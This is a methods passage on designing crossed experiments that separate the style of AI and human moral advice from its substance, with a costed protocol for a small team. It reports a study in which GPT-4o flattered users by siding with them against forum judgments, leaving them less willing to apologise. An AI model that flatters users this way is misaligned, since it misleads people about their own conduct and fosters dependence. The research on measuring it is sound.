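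Poor rewriting can make style and substance seem to interact when they don't. In the original table, two of the four versions could be untouched originals, but the other two would have to be rewrites. If rewriting lowered an answer's score by 0.3 points, human substance in AI style would score 4.6 instead of 4.9, and AI substance in human style would score 4.1 instead of 4.4. The average effects of style and substance would still be 0.7 and 0.2, but AI style would seem to add 0.4 points to human substance and 1.0 to AI substance, when it actually adds 0.7 to both. A study can avoid this by rewriting all four versions, so that any damage is spread evenly.

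In a crossed design, which presents each piece of moral advice in each style, researchers can measure how style changes raters' choices instead of inferring it from existing votes with a regression. But the result applies only to the styles tested.

### Warmth and flattery in a real experiment

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues used a crossed design to study sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with or flatter their users too much. In the experiment, 804 participants each imagined being the person in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum. Forum members had judged that person to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken that person's side.

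Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done, written in either a warm, informal style or a neutral, machine-like one. For the disapproving replies, GPT-4o rewrote a forum member's arguments in its own style. For the warm versions, it kept the content but wrote like a close friend.

People who read an approving reply felt 2.07 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the reply's quality 0.64 points higher. Warmth had no significant effect on any of these measures. Participants also rated their moral trust in the AI, meaning how honest, considerate and principled they thought it was. Warmth helped this rating less when the reply approved of the participant than when it disapproved. This may be because a friendly tone makes criticism seem well meant, which matters less for praise.

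This is good evidence that approval mattered more than warmth, but not that warmth has no effect on ratings. Warmth could plausibly have changed the rated quality of a disapproving reply by anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.6 points. Cheng and colleagues also used a small sample of four disputes and varied only one aspect of style. Length, organisation or vocabulary could matter more than warmth.

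The neutral replies put both the AI's substance and the forum member's into GPT-4o's prose, and people preferred the AI's. Style can't easily explain that preference, but the preferred answer still told people they were right when the forum thought they were wrong. Controlling for style therefore doesn't make a rating a measure of moral quality. The participants imagined themselves as the person in the dispute, and raters with no side in it would have less reason to want approval.

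### Padding, reasons and certainty

A crossed design measures the combined effect of everything that differs between the two styles. To find out which feature matters, a researcher can start with one answer and change one thing at a time. The sister's dilemma, in which her younger brother may quit his job to care for their mother, could have these versions:

| Version | Change to the short answer | What a higher rating would suggest |
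|---|---|---|
| Padded | Repeats in new words that planning requires accurate information | Raters reward length or apparent reasons |
| Good reason | Adds that the younger brother might be able to keep his job | Raters reward length, the new reason or both |
| Weak reason | Adds that families enjoy meetings more without secrets | Raters reward length or the number of reasons |
| Less certain | Says that she "should probably" tell the others | Raters reward caution |

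The padded, good-reason and weak-reason versions should be equally long. The difference in ratings between the good-reason and padded versions then shows how much the good reason raises ratings apart from its length. If the weak reason raises ratings as much as the good one, raters are probably responding to the number of reasons rather than their quality, as Petty and Cacioppo's less involved students did.

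The researcher needs more than their own opinion to classify a reason as weak. They could ask a separate group beforehand, as Petty and Cacioppo did, to judge a list of candidate reasons, and then use the ones judged strongest and weakest. Each reason should be one plain sentence. Specialists in ethics might be better judges than ordinary readers, though they will sometimes disagree.

If the padding used to lengthen an answer is clumsy, it may annoy raters into disliking the answer, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that raters don't reward length. Several people should write the padding, preferably by imitating the repetition in real AI answers.

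Steyvers and his co-authors have varied certainty separately from length, but for factual questions. A moral version of their experiment could present the same verdict and reasons with "she should", "she should probably" and "on balance, she should". It should include both dilemmas on which most people agree and dilemmas that divide them, because a hedge may raise ratings for one kind and lower them for the other. A separate group should read each version and say what they think the sister is being advised to do. If some readers think that "probably" leaves the choice open, the wording has changed the verdict for them.

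### Separate scores for clarity and moral soundness

A researcher can also leave the answers unchanged and ask raters to score clarity and moral soundness separately. This is easy to do, and it lets raters who enjoyed the writing say so in its own score. But separate scores did not significantly improve crowd workers' ratings in Wu and Aji's study, and a rater who likes the prose may give high scores for both.

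The researcher can use the padded answers to measure this problem. Padding adds no reasons, so it should not affect moral soundness. If the padded version scores 0.3 points higher for soundness than the short one, padding is affecting the soundness scores. The researcher can report that figure beside the main result, but should not subtract it from every AI answer's score, because real AI answers differ from human ones in more than padding.

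Having different people score style and moral substance may also help, because a rater who has just praised an answer's clarity may find it awkward to call the answer morally poor.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VERBAL TICS IN FRONTIER LANGUAGE MODELS*, similarly recommend that studies of chatbot prose measure separately how often a phrase recurs, whether it suits the context, and whether the answer gives the reader a false belief. Counting stock phrases of sympathy shows that a chatbot has a habit, but researchers have to check what the chatbot approved of to know whether it approved of something wrong.

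### Hiding the source

Raters should not know who wrote an answer, because a label can change what they think of the adviser without changing how much the advice influences them. In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 801 people read the same kind of AI-written replies, but some were told that a person had written theirs. The human label raised the reply's rated quality by 0.64 points and moral trust in the adviser by 1.09, but had no significant effect on how far participants felt in the right.

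Even without source labels, people in a crossed design may assume that all advice in AI style comes from an AI, including advice a human wrote. The measured effect of style then includes their attitude to AI. To separate the two, a researcher could add a group that sees both styles with randomly assigned source labels. If AI style has the same effect under either label, guesses about the source probably don't explain it. The researcher would need to tell participants afterwards that some labels were false.

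Researchers should also avoid drawing raters' attention to the source of the advice. Garcia and colleagues asked raters to guess the source after every answer, which suits a study of whether people can identify it. In a study of moral quality, it is better to ask once, after all the ratings.

### How many dilemmas, and how many answers?

Extra raters cannot make up for a shortage of dilemmas. Suppose the AI's lead varies from one dilemma to another with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With ten dilemmas, the average lead has a standard error of at least 0.5 / √10, or 0.16, however many raters take part. The margin of error is more than 0.3 points, so the study could not reliably detect a true lead of 0.2. With 60 dilemmas, the margin falls to about 0.13.

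The analysis should therefore treat the dilemmas as a random sample from a larger set, estimate how much the result varies between them, and include that variation in the margin of error. This works best if the researcher actually draws them at random, for example from all the letters to an advice column over two years. A researcher who picks them by hand may favour dilemmas that chatbots handle well.

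One answer per source is also too few, because a person may have a bad day and a model can give different answers to the same question. Garcia and colleagues were unusually thorough in collecting 30, but with even two answers per source, researchers can see whether the AI and human answers differ more from each other than answers within each group do.

### Deciding in advance

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting the data. It matters because a study of advice offers many chances to find a difference by accident. If raters answer ten unrelated questions and the true difference is zero on all of them, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues preregistered their experiments with participants, but Garcia and colleagues did not.

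The plan for a rewriting study also needs a rule for rejecting rewrites. Otherwise a team that dislikes its results could reread the texts and decide that the inconvenient ones had changed the meaning.

### A protocol for a small team

A small team could run a crossed study with about 800 raters as follows.

1. **Draw 60 dilemmas at random** from advice letters that appeared after the model's training data ends.
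2. **Collect four answers to each**, two from people and two from the model. Pay the people for 20 minutes per answer, so that they have time to think. Record the exact model version and the date. On 25 September 2026, for example, Xiaomi replaced one of its models without changing the name that developers use to reach it, as Wu, Li and colleagues note.
3. **Reduce each answer to an outline** of its verdict, conditions, reasons and facts. Someone outside the team should do this without knowing the source.
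4. **Write each outline in both styles**, using the same rewriter throughout. This produces 480 texts.
5. **Check the texts.** Two readers who haven't seen the outlines list the verdict and reasons in each text. The team corrects any text that doesn't match its outline, and drops both versions if a second attempt fails.
6. **Register the plan**, including the main comparison, the number of raters and the rule for dropping texts.
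7. **Have 480 people rate moral soundness from 1 to 7.** Each reads eight texts on different dilemmas, two from each of the four combinations. Another 120 people rate clarity in the same way.
8. **Test single features on 20 of the dilemmas.** A further 200 people each rate five texts, drawn from the short, padded, good-reason, weak-reason and less certain versions.
9. **Estimate the effects of style, substance and their interaction**, treating dilemmas, answers and raters as random. Report all four averages, so that readers can see any interaction for themselves.

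At $12 an hour, the raters and writers would cost about $3,400, plus the recruitment website's fees. The outlines and checks would take roughly 70 hours of careful reading, and a hurried team would be most tempted to skip them.

Even this study might miss a small effect of substance. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the effect of substance has a standard deviation of 0.5 between dilemmas, the standard error of the average effect is about √(1.5² / 960 + 0.5² / 60), or 0.08, where 960 is the number of soundness ratings for each of the four combinations. The study would almost certainly detect a style effect of 0.7, but would have only about a 70% chance of detecting a substance effect of 0.2. Doubling the number of raters would raise this chance to 78%. Spreading the original ratings over twice as many dilemmas would raise it to 85%, but the team would have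 twice as many texts to check.
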